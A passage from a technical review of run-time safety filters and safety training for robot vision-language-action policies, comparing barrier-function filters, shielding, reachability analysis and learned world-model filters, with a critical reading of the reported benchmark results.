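Most obstacles fall between these cases, and whether the gripper gets stuck depends on how sharply the front of the keep-out region curves. A gripper that always heads straight for its target gets stuck if the target is closer to the front than the front's radius of curvature. An elliptical region 40 cm wide and 12 cm deep has a radius of curvature of 67 cm at the front, so the gripper would get stuck on its way to a target 20 cm beyond the front, even with plenty of room to go around.

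Control theorists know this problem well. A 2020 paper cited in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) showed that barrier-function programs can create "undesirable asymptotically stable equilibria", resting points that the robot returns to when disturbed. A later paper, also cited there, identifies limit cycles as another problem, in which the robot repeats the same motion forever.

π0.5 starts each chunk from random noise, so a stuck robot may eventually get a command that frees it. That is a matter of luck, though, and in SafeLIBERO the robot has only 15 seconds on most tasks.

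### Slowing down along the policy's own path

Filters such as AEGIS treat each command separately. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) describe PACS, a filter that keeps the path of a whole chunk of commands and changes only how fast the robot moves along it. They built it for diffusion policies, which generate chunks from random noise, but it also works with VLA policies that output chunks.

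PACS adds up the joint displacements in a chunk to get a series of waypoints. It then computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that stays within the limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk.

A faster loop then checks the motion a thousand times a second. At each step, PACS considers the next short piece of the trajectory followed by an emergency stop along the same path. It computes every position the robot could occupy during that motion, and every position that nearby objects could reach given their top speed and the measurement error. If the two sets do not overlap, the robot carries out the next piece; otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The safety argument is inductive. The robot starts with a verified stop available and takes a new step only if another verified stop follows it.

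The policy has to keep working when the robot is slowed, so Römer and colleagues give it only camera images and joint angles. It receives no velocities, so a slow robot looks the same to it as a fast one.

PACS was tested in simulation on three tasks, with a ball moving across the table. The results table averages success over the tasks, with 100 runs of each.

| | Task success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hand controller, no filter | 91 |
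| PACS trajectories, braking switched off | 70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 4 |
| PACS, one command at a time | 41 |
| PACS, whole chunk | 69 |

The second row is the fair comparison for PACS, because converting hand commands to joint commands had already lowered success by 21 points. Braking lowered it very little further. The barrier filter's 4% success is so low that it is probably partly due to the set-up, since filters of the same kind left success near or above the unfiltered level on SafeLIBERO.

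The hardware test is better evidence. A Franka arm put red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones from the same table. The policy completed 80% of runs with PACS, 43% with the barrier filter, and 77% with no filter, but without a filter it broke the safety rule in every run. Römer and colleagues plotted the gripper's path against the region covered by the training demonstrations. When the person came close, the barrier filter often pushed the gripper out of that region and the policy struggled to recover, while PACS slowed the gripper down inside it.

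Their only VLA test used a small model called SmolVLA on one task, taking a block from a person's hand. The model completed 77% of runs without the filter and 80% with it.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on obstacles moving out of the way by themselves. If a bottle stands on the planned path, the robot stops in front of it and stays there if the next chunk follows the same path. Römer and colleagues leave static and nearly static obstacles, the kind SafeLIBERO originally tests, to future work. A filter could switch between the methods, braking for a passing hand and steering around a bottle, but it would need to know which obstacles will move.

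Keeping the path also matters if a person has approved the planned motion. A per-command filter minimises the change to the current command only. At twenty commands per second, if it shifts each command by 5 mm in the same direction, the hand is 10 cm off the approved path after one second. The hand might then pass over a laptop that the approved path avoided, even though every correction was the smallest possible. PACS keeps the approved path but not the approved timing. If the person agreed to the motion because the arm would be gone before a colleague arrived, that reason may no longer hold.

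### Correcting the chunk while the policy generates it

A third option is to intervene before the chunk is finished. π0.5 generates a chunk by flow matching. It starts with ten random commands, and at each of ten steps the network uses the camera images and the current chunk to compute how to change the chunk. These changes gradually turn the random commands into a usable motion.

English and colleagues correct the chunk between these steps. After each one, their method does the following:

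1. It adds up the displacements to predict the gripper's position after each of the ten commands.
2. It computes the clearance at each position, less a 1 cm margin, and checks that this value never falls by more than 90% from one command to the next. At twenty commands per second this corresponds to a barrier gain of 18, compared with 10 for AEGIS, so the gripper may approach faster.
3. If the check fails anywhere, it finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that fixes it. This means solving for 30 numbers, three per command, and takes less than a millisecond.
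4. It passes the corrected chunk to the network for the next step.

Since the method looks ten commands ahead, it can spread a correction over several of them. If the gripper has to be 4 cm further left by the eighth command, the smallest change is 5 mm in each of the first eight. A per-command filter would do little until the gripper was close and would then have to make a large correction. The network also receives the corrected chunk at the next step and can adapt the rest of the motion to it.

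On SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues report success in 81.62% of episodes, compared with 68.13% for AEGIS. The gap is widest in the Long suite, at 76.75% compared with 43.75%. They attribute this gap to corrections that build up when the robot has to pass the same obstacle several times.

The comparison favours English and colleagues' method in at least two ways. The AEGIS figures are identical to those Hu and colleagues published, which came from camera perception, whereas English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator. Their episodes also seem to have lasted longer. Hu and colleagues stopped Object episodes after 300 commands, but the new method averaged 305.62 on that suite and 484.30 on one task, so the robot had more time to finish unless the two groups counted steps differently.

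Park and colleagues provide a rough check because their fixed-region baseline also got its obstacle information from the simulator. It completed 54% of Long episodes, well below 76.75%, but their unfiltered policy completed 53%, compared with 36% for Hu and colleagues' unfiltered policy. Because the unfiltered policies differ this much, the true benefit of correcting inside the decoder could be much smaller than 33 points. The proposed explanation for the gain is plausible but still needs to be tested under equal conditions.

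Sinaei, Wu and Ebeigbe use a related method in *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* (2026). They combine the barrier values for all the steps of a chunk into one smooth function called a log-sum-exponential. In its usual form, this is

h = −(1/κ)·log(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh₁₀))

which is never larger than the smallest of the ten values. If h is non-negative, every step is safe. Smoothness costs some margin. With ten steps all at 3 cm of clearance and κ = 100 per metre, h is only 0.7 cm, so the method acts as if the gripper were 2.3 cm closer. The same quadratic program also limits joint speeds and penalises jerky changes between commands.

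They tested the method on a small SO-101 arm with π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence, using fixed forbidden regions such as a plane above the table. The safety rate was 15.0% with no filter, 68.18% with a barrier-filter baseline and 100% with their method. The success rates were 75.0%, 68.18% and 77.41%, respectively. These figures come from a little over 150 trials. If the trials were divided evenly, with about 50 per condition, the 100% safety rate would still be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 6%.

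Both methods change what the guarantee covers. The ordinary theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the safe set as it moves through real time. Sinaei and colleagues claim forward invariance in "the denoising time", from the first step of generation to the last, which means that the chunk stays in the safe set. This can show that the finished chunk is safe, but the robot will be safe only if it follows the predicted path and the obstacles don't move until the next call.

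English and colleagues make no formal claim about the robot. Their method also checks the chunk after the last step, so if the solver succeeds, the finished chunk satisfies the constraints. But the prediction covers only the gripper, and a chunk that was safe when issued isn't checked again during execution. A fast per-command filter underneath would add that check, but it would also bring back some of the old corrections.

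Sinaei and colleagues also bound how far their corrections shift the distribution of chunks the policy generates. This bound doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay in states like those in the policy's training data, since small changes to many chunks can add up.

### When no command passes

A filter that checks each command separately also needs a rule for what to do when its optimization problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces such cases to conflicts between safety conditions and motor limits.

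The filter first has to detect that no safe command exists. General-purpose solvers search numerically and stop when their answer is good enough, so a solver that fails to find a command may only have run out of steps. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for a single safety condition with a limit on each motor. In that case, the feasibility test sets every motor to whichever limit raises h fastest. If that doesn't satisfy the condition, no command will. The algorithm finishes in at most 14 steps for seven joints, but it would not cover Agarwal's filter, which has five conditions.

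Systems respond differently when the safety conditions conflict and no command satisfies them all. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's nominal command and logs the event, which leaves the robot unprotected. This is one reason Agarwal calls his reduction in collisions an empirical result. KNOWS makes an emergency stop, and OSCBF relaxes its constraints.

In the earlier example of a hand caught between a wall and a sliding object, the object hits the hand after 0.1 seconds if the hand stops, and after 0.03 seconds if the hand carries out its nominal command of 0.25 m/s toward the object. Neither rule would move the hand upward, out of the gap.

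Barrier functions built around a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, avoid the problem by always keeping that manoeuvre available. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of methods for self-driving cars, notes that this guarantees a solution only under stated assumptions. If another car cuts in too close and too fast, a collision may already be inevitable. The same can happen when a person suddenly reaches across a robot's workspace.

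*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes four fallbacks, in order. The robot first makes a stop that engineers have verified in advance. It then reverses to the last state in which it had an acceptable command, asks the planner for more options, and finally calls a human operator. The paper also recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each fallback alongside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not much use. None of the SafeLIBERO comparisons above reports these frequencies, although safe failures give some idea of them.

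A fallback also needs rules for returning control to the policy, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists among the requirements for safe switching. If the policy regains control in the same place with the same view, it may repeat the command that caused the stop.

### When stopping is unsafe

An emergency stop works well when nothing else is moving and the robot can hold its position. It fails if a trolley is rolling toward the arm, and it is a poor choice if the arm is halfway through pouring hot water or has pinned somebody's hand against the table.

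Stopping a VLA policy partway through a task may not be simple. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) examines policies trained not to perform a forbidden task. Several refused when they began from the task's starting position, but completed the task if they took over in the middle. The paper proposes SAFI, which trains the policy to hold its position when it is partway through a forbidden task, while also training it on its other skills.

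Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeLoop* that a robot that only stops will often stay stuck, so their system moves it back. The system leaves the policy's weights unchanged and adds a risk predictor built on a vision-language model. The predictor uses recent camera images and the proposed command to estimate the likelihood of a collision or an object failure, such as a drop, in the near future, and how soon it would happen.

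About once a second, a small network uses these estimates to decide whether to let the policy continue, save the arm's current position as a waypoint, or roll back. In a rollback, the arm follows a path checked for collisions to the saved waypoint with the lowest estimated risk, and the policy tries again. Because the policy samples its commands at random, the second attempt may differ from the first.

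Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on 24 simulated tasks with three VLA policies, and it reduced hazard rates by 56% to 75%. With one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the rate of hazards to the robot's body fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. If the arm cannot retrace its path in simulation, the system can restore a saved state, which is impossible on a physical robot.

A saved waypoint is a position that the predictor rated as low-risk, and Lou and colleagues say it is "not a formal certificate". Decisions are one second apart, so a hand moving at 0.25 m/s covers 25 cm between them, and the predictor has to detect a collision well in advance. Rolling back moves the arm but does not undo damage to the scene, such as a broken glass. A policy that makes the same mistake every time will repeat it after the rollback, so SafeLoop limits the number of rollbacks.

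### Safe moves that lead nowhere

A filter can output a command that passes the local safety check at every step and still steer the robot somewhere the policy has no chance of completing the task safely. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call such a move a safe dead end.

Whether a position is a dead end depends on the policy. A gripper behind a bottle may be in a dead end for π0.5, which never learned to reach around one, while a different controller could get out easily. A map of the free space will therefore not show every dead end.

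Nguyen and colleagues derive how a policy should choose if it could see all of its possible futures. The probability of choosing a move a should be proportional to

π(a) · e^(βR(a) − λC(a)) · Z(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gives the move, R(a) and C(a) are its immediate reward and safety cost, and β and λ set their weights. The last factor, Z(a), accounts for what happens after the move. When β and λ are zero, it is the probability that the policy will then finish the task safely. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but would finish safely 10% of the time after the first and 80% of the time after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the second move scores four times as high even though the policy is half as likely to choose it. If Z(a) is zero, the policy has no chance of finishing safely after the move.

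No robot can compute Z exactly while it is working, because it would have to simulate all of its futures. VICS-G, the method Nguyen and colleagues built, uses a substitute that takes little computation. It is a shield in the strict sense, normally executing whatever move the policy samples and stepping in when that move repeats one that has just failed or led to a collision, or breaks an explicit rule. It then compares up to 13 of the policy's candidate moves, scoring each by its probability, its predicted safety margin and a term based on recent events.

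The VICS-G tests used Safety-CHORES, a simulated benchmark in which a mobile robot finds, picks up and fetches objects in houses. They covered three tasks, each with two versions of the policy, one trained for success alone and one also trained for safety. The cost in the table is the average safety cost accumulated over an episode.

| Task and policy | Cost, policy alone | Cost, VICS-G | Reduction (%) | Success, policy alone (%) | Success, VICS-G (%) |
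|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 1.656 | 1.625 | 1.9 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 0.400 | 0.344 | 14.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Find object, standard | 7.965 | 3.385 | 57.5 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| Find object, safety-trained | 1.120 | 0.855 | 23.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Fetch, standard | 15.052 | 10.779 | 28.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 3.465 | 3.006 | 13.3 | 57.0 | 55.8 |

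The reduction in safety cost ranges from 1.9% to 57.5%, with success within 2.5 points of the unfiltered policy. A comparison method that considers only the next move and its safety margin reduced safety cost more, by 36.0% to 88.3%, but its success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points and its episodes ended sooner. Shorter episodes leave less time for collisions, so a low safety cost alone does not show that a method is better.

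The evidence for looking ahead is weaker than it appears in the table. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the term that stands in for the future, cost rose in four of the six settings. In the "find object, standard" setting, however, including the term raised cost and lowered success by 3 points. The 57.5% reduction was in that setting, so most of it probably came from the simpler rule of not repeating a move that has just failed. VICS-G also relies on safety costs and distances to the target that the simulator supplies, and nobody has tested it on a physical robot.

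A variant called VICS-R looks ahead more directly. At one point early in the episode, it simulates four continuations for each of up to three moves and picks the move that most often leads to safe completion. On the fetch task with the safety-trained policy, safe success rose from 27.91% to 30.23%, or four more episodes out of 172.

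## Shields that predict or learn what is unsafe

VICS-R chooses a move by simulating its consequences, so it can account for dangers that have nothing to do with distance. A barrier function needs a formula in quantities the robot can measure, and nobody has such a formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. A shield that predicts consequences instead needs a model, which engineers can write by hand or a network can learn from recordings.

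### A shield built from a rule and a rough model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build shields for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The designer supplies a rule written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The designer also supplies a model of the environment with a finite number of states. The model can be rough, but it must allow everything the real environment can do.

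The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank with an inflow valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer knows only that up to 1 litre flows out each second, and that 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open.

A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment may choose any change in the water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The program finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another such state. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until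 the tank holds 4 litres, because a tank with 3 litres could run dry during the three seconds the valve must stay closed. The game has 602 states, and building the shield takes less than a second.

The valve rule depends on the water level and on when the valve last moved. A logical shield can enforce such rules because its state records the relevant history. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation.

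A shield can act before the learner, limiting it to a list of safe actions, or after it, replacing unsafe actions. Only the second arrangement suits a finished VLA policy, because it doesn't require the policy to keep learning. In one version, the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Similarly, a filter might sample several action chunks from π0.5 and pick among them.

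The experiments were small, with robots on grids, a simulated car with eight possible headings, an Atari submarine game and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. A robot arm is much harder to abstract. Even with only ten positions for each of its seven joints, it has ten million configurations, not counting any objects around it. The proof also covers only environments that fit the abstraction, so the shield could let the tank run dry if water leaked out at 2 litres per second.

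### States from which failure is certain

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a robot will fail whatever it does. It needs a model f, which gives the next state for each state and command, and a margin function ℓ, which is negative in every state that counts as a failure. A computer then solves for a function V that satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot would ever reach if it did its best from state s onward.

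Suppose a hand is moving straight toward a wall and, at each step, can change its speed by at most 1 cm per step. The margin is its clearance from the wall. With 5 cm of clearance and a speed of 3 cm per step, the hand can brake to 2, 1 and then 0, which leaves clearances of 3, 2 and 2 cm, so V = 2. With 2 cm of clearance and the same speed, braking leaves 0, −1 and −1 cm, so V = −1 and a collision is certain, even though the hand hasn't touched the wall yet.

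The computation produces a monitor, V, and a safety policy. The sign of V indicates whether the robot can still stay safe from a given state. The safety policy always picks the command that leads to the highest V. A simple filter runs the nominal command while V is positive and otherwise switches to the safety policy.

Reachability analysis considers every possible command, so it finds the largest set in which the robot can stay safe. The earlier method, which builds a barrier function around one braking manoeuvre, finds a smaller set. The value function V can also serve as a barrier function, so the designer would not have to invent one that respects the motors' limits.

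V is difficult to compute for systems with many variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, a car described by its position and heading needs a million cells, and an arm described by seven joint angles and seven joint speeds needs 10²⁸. For systems this large, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, but the formal guarantee no longer holds for the approximation.

### Checking one backup at run time

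Model predictive shielding avoids computing V for every state. The version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses a learned policy, a backup policy, a model of the dynamics, and a set of states from which the backup is known to stay safe forever, such as standing still. At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's next command, then the backup policy from the resulting state. If the backup would reach the known set without an accident, that state is "recoverable" and the command runs. Otherwise the backup takes over.

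The safety proof is by induction, like the one for PACS. The robot starts in a recoverable state and moves only to other recoverable states. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses driving as an illustration, where a state is recoverable if the robot can brake safely to a stop.

The shield takes little compute because it tests only one backup, but this also makes it cautious. The hand in the earlier braking example needs 6.25 cm to stop, and it travels another 1.25 cm during the next 50-millisecond command. A shield with braking as its only backup would step in 7.5 cm from the obstacle, even if the hand could easily swerve around it.

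The backup also has no information about the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces it with a planner that searches for a short path only through recoverable states. The planner uses the learned policy's estimates of long-term reward to guide the search, so the robot can make progress on the task while avoiding the danger.

### Learning the danger from images

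All these methods need a model of the dynamics, and nobody has an accurate one for a soft bag full of candy. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both inputs to reachability analysis with learned ones.

The first is a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a set of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how a command will change them. The second is a classifier, which serves as ℓ. It learns from human-labelled images to give a latent state a positive score if the scene looks safe and a negative score if it shows a failure. Reinforcement learning then approximates V by trying out commands inside the world model, so this stage causes no further spills.

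In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, a rule that a keep-out region can't express. The unfiltered policy lifted the green block safely in 64% of 50 attempts and knocked over a red one in the rest. The latent filter raised safe lifts to 80%. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

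The performance of a competing filter, which estimates the probability of a violation, depended heavily on its risk threshold. At a 10% threshold, the robot completed 68% of lifts safely. At 5%, it left 70% of attempts unfinished and still knocked over a block in 22%.

For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of a Franka arm around an open bag of Skittles. Of these, 1,000 contained random motion, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag without spilling, and 150 showed it spilling candy. They then filtered a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not make a well-trained policy worse: that policy dropped one Skittle in 15 attempts with or without it.

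The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

The filter needs examples of failure, which seriously limits where it can be used. Spilling candy 150 times does little harm, but nobody would collect 150 recordings of a robot crushing a hand. The filter also has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all introduce errors.

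### Why a switching filter left the bag on the table

The hardware comparison above counts spills, which are weak evidence of whether the arm lifted the bag. A follow-up paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), counted both spills and lifts and found that a switching filter can prevent every spill by keeping the arm from lifting the bag.

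The natural fix is to use the learned V as a barrier function and adjust the command instead of replacing it. Among the commands that keep the next value of V above a set fraction of its current value, the filter chooses the one closest to the nominal command. This works only if V differs between better and worse commands.

A V computed from a classifier barely reflects how much room the robot has left to avoid failure. Suppose the classifier outputs +1 for every image without spilled candy and −1 for every image with it. V then stays close to +1 wherever the robot can still prevent a spill and drops sharply once it can't. Dragging the bag, lifting it gently and yanking it upward all score about the same until a spill is almost unavoidable.

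Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on how steeply V can change between neighbouring states. The bound grows in proportion to the steepness of the margin function, so a smooth margin function is enough for a smooth V. The paper also treats the bound as showing that a steep margin function always produces a steep V, which does not follow. The evidence that steep margins do harm is empirical. In a car simulation with a precisely computed V, nearly all sampled commands scored equally well under the classifier, while a smooth margin rated about half of them as less safe.

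The training data cause a second problem. Reinforcement learning estimates V mostly from the safety policy's own behaviour, and that policy may never pick up the bag. The estimates are then poor for commands near the nominal ones, which are the commands the filter has to compare.

LatentCBF, the method in the follow-up paper, changes the training in two ways:

1. It teaches the margin function to score safe images above failures while penalising slopes that stray from a set steepness along the lines between the two. This needs no labels beyond the original safe or failed ones.
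2. It takes half of the data for learning V from the task policy.

The filter's optimisation is no longer a simple QP, so the filter samples about 7,600 commands, discards those that break the condition and executes the remaining one closest to the policy's command. This takes about 10 milliseconds. If no sample passes, the safety policy takes over.

The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The table combines them.

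| Filter | Spilled (%) | No spill, bag not lifted (%) | Lifted without a spill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching filter | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Barrier filter, classifier margin | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled wherever it would have spilled, so it completed no more lifts than the unfiltered policy. LatentCBF lifted the bag safely every time from the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, but in only 40% of trials from the position where the policy varied its grasp. Some of the remaining stalls happened because its corrections pushed the policy into unfamiliar states, as also happened with AEGIS.

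The paper's introduction reports "45% smoother interventions" for LatentCBF in the car simulation, compared with a switching filter that uses the same smooth margin. The average change to a command was 1.1 with LatentCBF and 2.0 with that filter. The switching filter with the classifier margin averaged 1.5, so LatentCBF's reduction relative to it is about 27%. The bag results are stronger evidence for LatentCBF, though they come from one task and one kind of bag.

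### Looking ahead with an exact simulator

All these learned filters depend on the quality of their predictions. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) asks what a filter could achieve with perfect predictions. This single-author study is entirely in simulation, so the filter can predict perfectly by using an exact copy of the simulator as its world model.

π0.5 starts each chunk from random noise, so different noise gives different chunks. At each decision the filter saves the simulator's state, runs the policy's nominal chunk for all ten commands and restores the state. If nothing goes wrong, the robot executes the first five commands as usual. If something does, the filter simulates 15 other chunks from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions: lifting the hand about 2 cm, and lifting it while moving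 slightly away from the nearest object that isn't the target.

An episode counts as unsafe if the robot disturbs a bystander object, presses too hard, hits itself or tilts what it carries too far. The limits come mostly from the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark. On LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, π0.5 completed 88.0% of episodes, but only 70.5% of episodes were safe by this standard.

The filter raised the share of safe episodes for all three policies tested (π0.5, π0-FAST and SmolVLA). On LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered scenes, the gain ranged from 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. On three RoboCasa kitchen tasks the gain was 30.8 points, but most of it came from a coffee-mug task that π0.5 rarely completed. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, and episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. Overall task success fell from 88.0%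 to 83.0%.

### Detecting danger and choosing between commands

A real robot has no exact copy of the world, so Bolla tried learned substitutes. He trained six safety critics, networks that predict the probability of a violation, on simulator labels for all 16 chunks at 46,202 decisions. Five received the proposed chunk as part of their input, while the sixth received only the current state.

The usual score for such a critic is AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Pooled over all decisions, the critics that received the action chunk scored between 0.778 and 0.864. The critic that never received it also scored 0.864, so the pooled score reflects how well a critic recognizes dangerous situations, not how well it chooses between chunks.

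For example, suppose all 16 chunks are safe in one state, while 12 are unsafe and 4 are safe in another. A critic that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every chunk in the first state and 0.8 to every chunk in the second has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but it cannot distinguish the safe chunks from the unsafe ones in the second state.

When Bolla compared only the 16 chunks at a single decision, the five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560. At decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe and at least one alternative was safe, the best critic picked a safe chunk 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick, but still did much worse than the exact simulator.

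Models that predict the future did no better. A learned dynamics model scored 0.571. A latent world model on the same kind of image features as the Skittles filter scored 0.46 and 0.45 on the two suites. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video, misplaced disturbed objects by a median of 6.5 mm, while assuming that they would not move gave an error of 5.8 mm.

These results do not directly refute the latent filters. The switching version has its own safety policy, so it does not choose among the policy's chunks. LatentCBF does rank commands at one state, and it uses a smooth margin and mixed training data to try to make that possible. Its bag results suggest that a network can learn the ranking for one object and one task. Bolla's critics had little data from which to learn such a ranking, since only 1,641 of the training decisions offered both safe and unsafe chunks. Adding more such decisions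 improved the ranking slightly but did not detectably change how often the critic picked a safe chunk.

The exact simulator was also sensitive to errors in object positions, which Bolla tested by shifting the positions that the filter received. With a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, the filter still detected unsafe chunks well (AUROC 0.95), but the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 61%. When the filter controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. The displacement check caused part of this loss because it compares each object's position with its starting point, so it makes mistakes when the position is wrong.

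By comparison, Agarwal's barrier filter kept 92% of its collision reduction when the keep-out region was misplaced by 25 mm. The two studies measure different things, but the difference is plausible because the barrier filter only has to steer away from an ellipsoid that includes a margin, whereas the lookahead has to predict whether a light touch will push a cup more than 5 mm.

A small median error is also not enough, because rare large errors cause much of the loss. A network that located objects from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for bystander objects, yet 6.5 points less of the gain remained than with artificial errors of about the same median. For the objects the robot was handling, one error in ten exceeded 19.5 mm. In a quarter of decisions, the errors made it look as if a violation had already happened, so the filter didn't react to a new one. Errors in physical constants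 also matter, and in an offline test on LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction led to more bad choices than a 9 mm position error.

The fallback motions complicate the paper's main claim. In 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe, none of 64 chunks from the policy was safe, so ranking them could not have helped. Bolla therefore ran a simpler filter that tries the two fallbacks whenever the nominal chunk fails, without ranking other chunks. It came within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, though it reduced task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points instead of 5. For π0.5, then, most of the benefit comes from something close to model predictive shielding, which tests the proposed chunk and keeps a decent backup ready. This still requires a model that can predict whether a particular chunk is unsafe, which the critics could not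 do reliably.

Another test supports using filters that adjust commands. At 171 decisions where all 64 sampled chunks had failed, drawing 64 more found a safe one 6.4% of the time, while small systematic changes to the nominal chunk found one 76.6% of the time. The policy's samples are too similar to one another for drawing more to help much. However, replacing the fallbacks with these edits did not improve safety in 100 paired episodes, perhaps because the filter's safety rate was already 93%.

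These checks don't run in real time. On an eight-core machine, a check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the nominal chunk was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't, while the robot executes each set of five commands in 0.25 seconds. Faster hardware could shorten the checks, but they would still need an exact state to copy, which isn't available in a physical kitchen.

### Safety trained into the weights

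A designer can avoid run-time prediction by training the policy itself to be safe. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, does this with constrained reinforcement learning. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) describes SafeVLA's training as maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected total safety cost below a limit. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ while the average cost is above the limit.

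The limit applies to an average, so a limit of 1 per episode allows 99 episodes at 0 and one at 100. The penalty also applies everywhere, so it can make the policy too cautious in situations that pose no danger.

ShieldVLA is meant to correct both faults using reachability. During training, a critic learns an approximation of V from camera images. The policy trains on the task reward alone in states the critic rates as safe, and only to raise the safety value in all other states. ShieldVLA does not run a shield when the robot is deployed.

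The critic needs a margin for every frame. To avoid labelling frames by hand, Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model rate each one on several scales, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They calibrate the weighted sum of the ratings against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Replacing this graded margin with a plain collision signal cut success on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, from 54% to 31%, for much the same reason that the classifier margin failed on the Skittles bag. It also cut safety cost from 6.9 to 2.8, so part of the graded margin's higher success comes from taking more risk.

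The table compares the methods over 200 simulated episodes per environment. Success means reaching the goal without a single violation.

| Environment | Success: no safety training (%) | Success: SafeVLA (%) | Success: ShieldVLA (%) | Cost: no safety training | Cost: SafeVLA | Cost: ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 8 | 22 | 32 | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 30 | 34 | 54 | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
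| Safety-CHORES navigation | 45 | 59 | 68 | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 15 | 34 | 49 | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching | 10 | 34 | 45 | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA, but the reductions in their table average about 47%. They also ran the competing SafeVLA method themselves to get its figures. ShieldVLA is still ahead in every row, but in the arm task, where the only obstacle was one cylinder, it failed to reach the goal without a violation in more than half of the episodes.

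*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA policy using safety costs that a video world model predicts for the policy's actions. This lets training account for harm that comes later, but it relies on the kind of prediction that Cosmos Policy got wrong in Bolla's tests.

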